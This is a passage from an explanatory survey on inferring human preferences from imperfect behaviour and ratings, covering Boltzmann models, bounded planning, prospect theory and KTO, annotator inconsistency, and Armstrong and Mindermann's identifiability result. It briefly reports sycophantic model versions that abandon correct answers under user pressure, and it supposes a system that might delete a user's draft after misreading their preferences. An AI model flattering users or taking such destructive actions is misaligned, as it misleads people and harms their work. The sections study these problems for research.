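A person may also miss a good option because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider it. Suppose the ground is safe and the 8-step route leads to a different goal, worth 20. That route now scores 12, against 6 for the short one. A walker who plans only five steps ahead never finds the larger goal and takes the short route every time. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 predicts this choice about once in 400 walks, so it will infer that the second goal is worth less than 14 to the walker. Lowering β doesn't fix this,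 because the learner would then predict equally frequent mistakes when the walker can see the larger goal.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models how a person searches for a plan. The simulated person explores a limited, random number of possible situations, follows a partial plan to the most promising one, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. To infer the person's goal, the algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It drops guesses that the person's actions contradict and extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it.

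One test was a maze game in which each key opens one door and the player wants one of three gems. Players sometimes turned back for a forgotten key, or used a key too early and got stuck. Eight people watched ten such games and guessed the goal as play went on. The algorithm's guesses correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model was slow to update its guesses when a player turned back, because it treats undoing a step as ordinary noise.

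The gain in accuracy is less clear. Three-quarters of the way through a game, the new algorithm ranked the true gem first 74% of the time. The standard Boltzmann method did so 33% of the time, which is no better than chance, but only because its calculations never converged in such a large maze. When the researchers supplied the players' paths in advance, it reached 80%. The replanning model's main proven advantage is therefore speed. It takes under a second per step, compared with about two and a half minutes for the Boltzmann method without those paths. The replanning model was also right 79% of the time on games played by five real people.

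*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies the approach to robots that learn from a few demonstrations. It represents the demonstrator's intent as a short program and tests each candidate program by running a robot planner with limits on both its choice of subtasks and its detailed movements.

People differ in how far they search, and Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer this from behaviour. They write the chance of an action as

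$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b P_i(b)\, P(a \mid s, r, b)$$

where $b$ is the amount of computation and $P_i(b)$ is how often person or group $i$ spends that amount. The sum looks expensive, since it covers every budget. But many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so a single run to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

| Task | Whose behaviour | Inferred budgets: correct predictions | Comparison model: correct predictions |
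| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the next move in a maze | Simulated planners | 44% | 20% |
| Working out which colour a speaker means, grouped by skill | People | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| The same colour game, grouped by difficulty | People | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Choosing the next chess move, grouped by player's rating | People | 44.17% | 43.77% |

The large gain comes from simulated planners that followed the model exactly. With real people the differences are tiny, and in one case the comparison model did better. The inferred budgets are more persuasive than the predictions. In chess they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as expected if they measure how much people think. But everyone in the chess data wanted to win, so the experiment doesn't show that modelling budgets helps to discover what people want. *Identifying Informative Environments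 for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* chooses test environments that will reveal more about a person's limits, since many tasks reveal little.

### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Ordinary planning rests on one equation, the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation by the best action available in it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

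Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, create a range of biases by altering one part of it at a time.

| Part | Change | Person it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\max_a$ | Use the Boltzmann rule | Makes random errors |
| $P$ | Raise each probability to a power and rescale | Overrates or underrates their control over chance events |
| $P$ | Multiply each probability by $e^{\omega(r + \gamma V)}$ and rescale | Is an optimist (ω above 0) or a pessimist (ω below 0) |
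| $r$ | Pass rewards through a curve | Feels losses more than gains |
| The sum of $r$ and $\gamma V$ | Take a maximum instead | Judges an experience by its best moment |
| γ | Shrink it, plan a fixed number of steps, or discount hyperbolically | Is short-sighted |

Suppose the walker has a real 1-in-10 chance of falling and is an optimist with ω = 0.02. Surviving the cliff path is worth 6, so its probability is multiplied by $e^{0.12}$, while the probability of a fall is multiplied by $e^{-2}$. After rescaling, the walker plans as if the chance of a fall were 1.3%. The cliff path then looks worth 4.6 instead of -4.6, and the walker prefers it to the safe route.

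Once a bias is written as an equation, a learner can use it to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, as with any other feedback model. Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people in 20 small random environments, with 64 candidate reward functions in each. For every bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which a learner with enough data and a correct model of the bias inferred the reward function better than it could from a perfectly rational person. The researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

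Perfect planners with different reward functions often behave identically. On safe ground, a perfectly rational walker takes the short route whether the penalty per step is 1 or 2. A Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 0.25 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so a learner with the right β can work out the penalty. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a learner can infer the reward function completely from Boltzmann behaviour but can learn nothing about it from rational behaviour.

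Short-sightedness had a similar effect in a driving simulator. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four candidate reward functions, so watching them removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed and went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot, so watching them removed about half of that uncertainty.

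**This gain depends entirely on modelling the bias.** When the learner assumed Boltzmann errors with β = 10 and the person had some other bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The high β may explain part of this, since overestimating a person's reliability does more harm than underestimating it, as described earlier. Choosing roughly the right bias mattered more than modelling it precisely. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors. The same was true of a learner that assumed a fixed planning horizon for someone who actually had a low γ.

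These results come entirely from simulated people with one known bias each. Real people mix several, and it can be hard to tell which is at work. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A system that assumes hyperbolic discounting may infer instead that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again. (A later section covers attempts to learn the bias from data.)

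In language model training, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann rule but adjusts β to the responses an annotator is comparing, on the view that only some responses provoke a bias. A low β makes the reward model learn less from a comparison that may be biased, but it can't represent a bias that reliably favours the worse answer.

### Risk, loss and language model training

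Loss aversion, the exception in the simulations by Chan and colleagues, is also the bias with the best-known formula. *Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with gambles, has people judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or loss from a reference point $z_0$:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \geq z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

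The numbers are medians from experiments with money. The exponent makes each further point of gain or loss count for a little less, and the 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain. In the full theory, people also distort probabilities, giving too much weight to unlikely, extreme outcomes.

Suppose the chance of a fall is 3%. The cliff path is worth 2.8 on average and the safe route 2, so someone who maximises the average takes the cliff path. But suppose the walker judges outcomes relative to the safe route's 2 points. Crossing the cliff path safely is then a gain of 4, which feels like 3.4, and a fall is a loss of 102, which feels like 132. The cliff path now averages 0.97 × 3.4 - 0.03 × 132, or about -0.7, so the walker takes the safe route. A learner that assumes the walker maximises the average has to explain this choice differently, perhaps by inferring that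 the walker values a fall at less than -127.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, build a version of this curve into language model training. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It learns from single answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, it computes

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(c\,(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(c\,(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

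and adjusts the model to make the average $v$ as large as possible. The quantity $r$ is the same comparison that DPO uses, with $\pi$ as the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the original one. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained and original models, which the software estimates by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. A desirable answer counts as a gain if its $r$ is above $z_0$. The logistic function σ replaces the power curve, which made training unstable, and $c$ sets how quickly it flattens. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ take the place of the 2.25. The method leaves out the distortion of probabilities.

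KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers. They also changed parts of KTO's formula and measured the effect on a school mathematics test and a set of hard reasoning tasks.

| Training method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard KTO, equal weights | 53.5% | 52.6% |
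| KTO without a reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with undesirable answers weighted double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO with desirable answers weighted double | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| KTO with a straight line instead of a curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |

These results are weak evidence that annotators judge text as prospect theory describes. The reference point and the curve both help, which fits the theory. But standard KTO has no loss aversion, the theory's best-known feature, and adding it made the results worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is either neutral or the opposite of loss aversion. The training data for these tests also came from synthetic feedback, and the mathematics test checks for right answers, so human feelings about loss have little obvious bearing on either.

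The paper gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that the curve flattens at both ends, so an answer with a very high or very low $r$ has almost no effect on training. If someone has marked a bad answer as desirable, the model tends not to fit that mark. When annotators contradict each other, KTO with equal weights pushes the model towards the majority's choice, while DPO can in the worst case favour the minority's. Any curve of this shape would resist noise in the same way, whatever its origin. KTO also takes each mark at face value and doesn't model how a person decides to give it, so it can't be judged as an accurate or inaccurate model of annotators. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the curve for money is almost certainly different from the way people judge text.

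Later researchers have often adopted KTO for practical reasons. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be factual, uses KTO because it works with single labels and tolerates imbalanced data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts the loss to safety in continuous control, where avoiding bad outcomes matters more, so weighting losses more heavily may be useful whether or not annotators do so themselves.

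Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, restore an assumption that KTO left out, that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs as they do those of money gambles. They alter DPO, KTO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO to match. Models trained with the altered methods on suitable data collected in advance followed instructions as well as models trained on fresh samples of their own output, a slower process. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, the change let training draw new samples up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy. No person judges those answers, so the benefit there can't come from matching an annotator's perception. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave to future work the question of which value curve and reference point describe people's judgements of text.

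## Unstable preferences and disagreement in ratings of language model answers

The feedback models described so far differ in how they link preferences to answers, but they all assume that a person has definite preferences that stay the same from one question to the next. Someone paid to score a chatbot's greeting out of 100 may have no opinion of it. Reward inference then has no preference to recover, however well the model accounts for noise, false beliefs or short-sightedness.

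*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem back to survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that on several political issues, many people who answered the same question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. An answer with no opinion behind it is called a *non-attitude*. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

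People may also form a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind, as Paul Slovic argued in 1995. Such a *constructed preference* is real at the time but depends on wording, order and context. People sometimes choose A over B but score B higher, and they respond differently to a "90% survival rate" than to the equivalent "10% mortality rate".

Even annotators with firm preferences may be judging different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Their votes can conflict even if they would agree about which answer is more informative.

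The Boltzmann rule can account for some of this inconsistency. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a system can treat that as a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often reasonable. But the rule can't distinguish someone who finds two answers equally good from someone who has no opinion. And if people's votes depend on the wording or order of the answers, the reward model will learn to reward those features instead.

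### Asking the same question twice

Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether an answer reflects a real preference, which should stay the same after a delay, a rewording or a change in the order of the options, and should fit the person's answers to related questions. Large changes over time suggest a non-attitude, while changes with the wording suggest a constructed preference. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass all of these tests. To find this kind of misreading, researchers have to interview annotators or compare how different groups answer each item.

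The researchers applied two of the tests to public datasets. In the first, PRISM, people from many countries rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Some annotators rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), their two scores differed by at least 15 points. The prompt, answer and model were identical in 44 of these cases, and the researchers sorted these 44 by likely cause.

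| Kind of response | Example, with one person's scores | Suggested handling | Share of the 44 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators | 9% |
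| Genuine but unsettled preference | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it | 2% |

These shares cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. The researchers sorted the ratings by content, calling an unstable rating a non-attitude if the exchange gave no plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference if there was more than one reasonable way to judge the exchange. The split therefore depends partly on which exchanges came up twice. PRISM's annotators also scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, so a plain greeting may have received 100 beside worse replies and 10 beside better ones.

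In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The prompts included three pairs that meant the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

These swings don't simply cancel out. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. **Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.** A developer's decision about whom to exclude could therefore change which requests a model learns to refuse.

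It is less clear which verdicts are right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the 13-point gap. Filtering would then remove some people for being permissive rather than unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers probably can't avoid it by recruiting different people.

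### Explaining a choice they never made

Annotators can also lose track of a preference moments after stating it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, participants saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, with a heading identifying it as their choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. They did not report the other 91% (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

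Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and the rate is close to the 87% in the original experiment, where people chose between faces. The result shows that annotators don't reliably check a record of their own choice, and that reasons collected afterwards may describe the wrong answer. In 21% of the swaps, the person's justification drew on the answer they had just rejected. One person praised a rejected answer as accurate although it described Lucifer as a planet.

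The experiment does not show that people had no preference, because they chose with both answers in view, and the swap came later, with one answer hidden. In 35% of the swaps, the justification matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they evidently remembered something about it. Others may have suspected a technical fault and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Ordinary annotation records only the choice, which in this experiment came before the swap.

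A better test of stability would be to show people the same pair again, which Wu leaves to future work. (A later section covers Wu's experiments on reward models trained with corrupted labels.)

### Length, agreement and effort

People can consistently prefer something other than quality. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured what people rewarded in PRISM, using 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for the model and the answer's position on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.9 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with a rating 2.1 points lower. Similarity to the prompt, a rough measure of relevance, was associated with a rating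 3.7 points higher.

People also perceived longer answers as more factual. The density of numbers and names, which the researchers had chosen as a sign of factual content, had almost no association with how factual an answer seemed.

Longer answers may contain more information, so this isn't proof of a bias towards length. The data date from late 2023, when the median answer had only 57 words, and the effect of length could be weaker for answers that are already long. The effect was smaller, at 1.8 points, when people rated two answers from the same model. Taste also explains some of it, since people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

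Chen and colleagues also found evidence that people don't make up all their preferences on the spot. Before the conversations, participants had rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. These priorities didn't predict how much weight people gave to the text features meant to measure each quality. But participants who had said they cared about a quality gave relatively high ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. People seem to have fairly stable preferences about the qualities they perceive, but length and layout influence what they perceive.

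A confident tone may have a similar influence. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. As evidence that position affects choices, Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Shuffling the answers stops position from consistently favouring one of them, but position then adds noise, which narrows the gaps between the learned scores.

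Working conditions could also affect ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress might shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction, and averaging their ratings wouldn't remove that shift. They propose a way to test this but report no measurements.

The evidence on agreement with the rater is firmer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one language model. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another to be gently supportive, and a third to agree with the user almost regardless. The fourth had no extra instructions. One group of 200 people used one of these versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had drafted.

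People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though their final emails were about equally good with all four. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to change its answers. The accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the version without extra instructions 60%, and the most agreeable version 9%.

Extra flattery, however, did not raise ratings above those of the ordinary version. The ordinary version may already have been agreeable enough, since it endorsed users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. The participants never saw the questions from the accuracy test, so their ratings show a dislike of being challenged more than a dislike of accuracy. (A later section explains how training can turn this dislike into sycophancy.)

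People can also give lower ratings to help that requires effort from them. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research had 297 people write a professional brief with an AI assistant. For about half of them, the assistant asked who the brief was for and what it should achieve, then offered ways to break up the task, before drafting anything.

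These people wrote better briefs, by 0.09 points on a scale of 1 to 4 when a language model scored the briefs, and by 0.44 points in a smaller sample that people scored. They also did better on a second brief, which everyone wrote without the extra questions. Yet they rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a scale of 1 to 5.

A system trained on those ratings would learn to stop asking the questions. Whether that would be a mistake depends on what people meant by "helpful". The questions raised the average time from 16 minutes to 28 and made the work feel harder, so anyone who wanted an adequate brief quickly had good reason to rate the assistant lower. Those who wanted the best possible brief could not easily tell that theirs had improved, because they had used only one version of the assistant when they rated it.

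### Adding up people who disagree

Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Some of this disagreement is noise, but people also want different things, and standard RLHF fits a single set of scores to everyone's votes.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and the other 40% prefer B by 5 units. On average, B is better by 1.4 units (0.4 × 5 - 0.6 × 1). But votes don't record how strongly each person prefers an answer. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A gets 60% of the votes, and a Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

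Annotators' mistakes can correct this. If each person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, those who prefer B by 5 units almost never vote for A, while those who prefer A by 1 unit vote for B 27% of the time. A's share of the vote falls to 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.007, or 44%, and the fit ranks B first. The fit ranks A first only if β is above about 1.6. More reliable annotators can therefore make the fit worse at finding the answer with the highest average value.

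Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need the money.

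The annotator's task can also be hidden context. For example, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic combines comparisons of answers for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets receives the answers but not the criterion used to compare them. Even the fluctuating impressions in Thurstone's model fit the definition of hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what a Bradley-Terry fit does with hidden context. Write $p(a \succ b)$ for the share of votes that $a$ gets against $b$, counting an option's match with itself as half a win. An option's *Borda count*, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of winning across all $m$ options:

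$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{b} p(a \succ b)$$

With unlimited data in which every pair is equally common, the fitted scores put the options in the order of their Borda counts. The reason is that at the best fit, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins (apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite):

$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{r}_a - \hat{r}_b)}} = \sum_b p(a \succ b)$$

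Every term on the left is larger for an option with a higher score $\hat{r}_a$, so that option also has a higher Borda count.

With only two options, this amounts to majority rule. With more, the order of A and B can depend on what else is in the data. Suppose everyone thinks a third answer, C, is slightly worse than B, and everyone votes without error. A still gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, so its Borda count is 0.57. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so its count is 0.63. The fit therefore ranks B first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

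The people who prefer A could reverse this by pretending to like C better than B, which would lower B's count to 0.43 and put A first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the problem is general, and that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Real datasets rarely compare every pair equally often, so the best-fitting order may not even match the Borda order. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a cube. The outcomes they compared came mostly from the model's own predictions. The best-fitting order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions.

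### What pooled votes leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* to detect hidden context. It gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the score depends on something outside the reward model's input. On the combined Anthropic data, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels showing which criterion each comparison used.

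A designer can then penalise answers with a wide range of scores. In the experiments, this greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred harmful answers to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards, often by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness.

A range of scores still doesn't reveal who wants what, and pooled votes may not contain that information. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50-50. The same would happen if nobody had a preference and everyone answered at random. **Pooled votes on pairs can't distinguish a population with strong opposing views from one with no views at all.**

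Rankings of all three answers would distinguish the divided population from people who answer at random. In the divided population, nobody puts B first, while people who answer at random put it first a third of the time. Raheja and Pochhi cite a general result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers can't identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. In this example, linking several votes to the same person would also work, because anyone in the divided population who picks A over B will also pick B over C.

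Knowing who cast each vote helps only if each person cast enough votes. The median PRISM participant had six conversations. Chen and colleagues found that participants differed consistently in what they rewarded, especially in how much they valued length, but six conversations were too few to measure these differences well. Adding information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people have in common improved them by 1.11 points.

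Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value this missing information can cost. They assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1. A training method's *distortion* is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person casts one vote and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

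$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and the others at slightly more than 0. With the right group sizes, the votes on every pair of answers split evenly, so they don't show which answer is special, even though it has a much higher average value. This happens because the logistic curve flattens, so people who already choose an answer nearly every time can't show in their votes that they care about it even more.

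Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard RLHF is at most the square of this formula when there is no penalty for moving away from the original language model.

| β | Distortion that no method can rule out | Upper limit for standard RLHF without the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

At β = 5, even the best method might achieve only 40% of the highest possible average value. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the same kind of scores to users' votes, so its top-ranked model could also provide much less value on average than the best model.

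The penalty makes RLHF's worst case much worse, so that it grows exponentially with β and, for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, has no limit. The same applies to DPO. In the example behind the exponential result, most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. The fitted scores match those comparisons closely and the rest poorly, but the penalty restricts the trained model to the other answers, whose scores are misleading.

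*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this by not using scores. It looks for a policy whose answers would get at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other policy within the permitted distance of the original model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the value given by the formula above, with or without a limit on that distance.

These are worst cases, and the loss in a real population may be much smaller. The calculation also assumes that different people's values can be compared on one scale. B is better than A on average only if a unit means the same to both groups. Since fitted scores measure value in units of noise, someone who chooses more consistently would appear to care more. A designer who doesn't accept such comparisons between people may prefer to follow the majority, and would then count A's lead as correct.

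## Assuming the bias or learning it from behaviour

Nearly every model described so far needs a designer to say how people go wrong. The designer picks hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon or a list of faults that evaluators miss, then estimates the remaining numbers from data. Simulations by Chan and colleagues showed that a bad pick can be worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether, and psychologists discovered many biases only recently.

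A theorem shows that a learner cannot, in general, infer both what a person wants and how they are biased just by watching them, however long it watches. The practical question is therefore how much a designer has to assume before the learner can infer the rest from data.

### Four explanations of one walk

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The person's policy is $\pi = p(R)$, and the learner has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$.

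Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem as easy as possible by assuming the learner already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Suppose the cliff path is safe and the walker always takes the long route anyway. At least four pairs of planner and reward function fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | Short route | Long route | What an assistant acting on this would do |
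| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the best route | Step +1, goal +10 | 14 | 18 | Lead the walker the long way |
| Always picks the worst route | Step -1, goal -10 | -14 | -18 | Keep the walker away from the goal |
| Takes the long route out of habit | Everything 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Mixes up the two lengths, then picks the route that looks best | Step -1, goal +10 | 6 | 2 | Lead the walker the short way |

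The first two rows have exactly opposite reward functions, yet all four rows predict the same walk every time.

The theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function as a description of what the person wants.

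Watching the person in more places doesn't help here, because the policy already covers every place, though it can resolve milder ambiguities, as with the fenced cliff earlier. If the walker took the short route on wet days, the habit in the third row would become "long when dry, short when wet".

A system that has to act on such evidence can't play safe either. Write $\text{Reg}(\pi, R)$ for how much less reward the system's policy earns under $R$ than the best policy would. Then for any policy the system might follow,

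$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

For some reward function that fits the person's behaviour, the system's policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would. Suppose the walker can stay at home for 0 points, take the short route for 6 or take the long route for 2. A system that picks the long route loses 4 points compared with the short route. If every sign is reversed, staying at home is best and the system loses 2. The two losses always add up to the gap between the best and worst options, here 6, so one of them must be at least 3.

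A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out in a published review (2018) that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound in 2017 for systems that observe a corrupted reward. The reviewer advised giving more emphasis to the paper's other result, which concerns simplicity.

### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

A learner can usually get around theorems of this kind in practice by preferring simple explanations, since most of the many explanations that fit any set of data are contrived. One might hope that such a learner would choose "wants to get there quickly but mixed up the paths" over "wants nothing and obeys a habit".

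Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a person's true planner and reward function are not the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.

Some silly pairs come very close to this minimum, because a few lines of code can turn the policy into any of them. One pairs the habit with a reward of 0. Another pairs a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Negating both parts of that pair gives another pair that also fits.

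The minus signs are a problem for sensible explanations too. Define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, then so does $(-p, -R)$, and writing it down takes hardly any extra code. **A preference for simplicity can't tell a reasonable reward function from its exact opposite.**

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the remaining claim, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the silly ones, but don't prove it. They start with an experiment on *anchoring*, in which irrelevant information (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to specify how strong this effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, while the silly pairs contain none of this detail.

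They add that the dividing line depends on who draws it. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer people's wants from their behaviour and have not found one.

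These arguments are weaker than the rest of the paper. They show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. If the brain produces behaviour by combining something like wants and planning, the reasonable pair might be the shortest program for the policy, and the habit would then be slightly longer.

The same reasoning also seems to imply that simplicity is no help in physics. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still find simplicity useful. The usual answer is that physicists mainly have to predict, including what would happen in experiments nobody runs, whereas dividing a policy into wants and errors is a further step that is never needed for prediction. One of the NeurIPS reviewers complained that an early draft simply assumed the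 crucial complexity, but found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

Even if the objection is right, simplicity isn't enough to infer a person's reward function. The reversed pair is still about as simple as the true one, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain dozens of parts, none of them recognisable as "what the person wants". Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the habit, because it runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex removes the silly pairs above, but a pair that uses the habit in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the other half could still meet that requirement.

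### What has to come from outside the data

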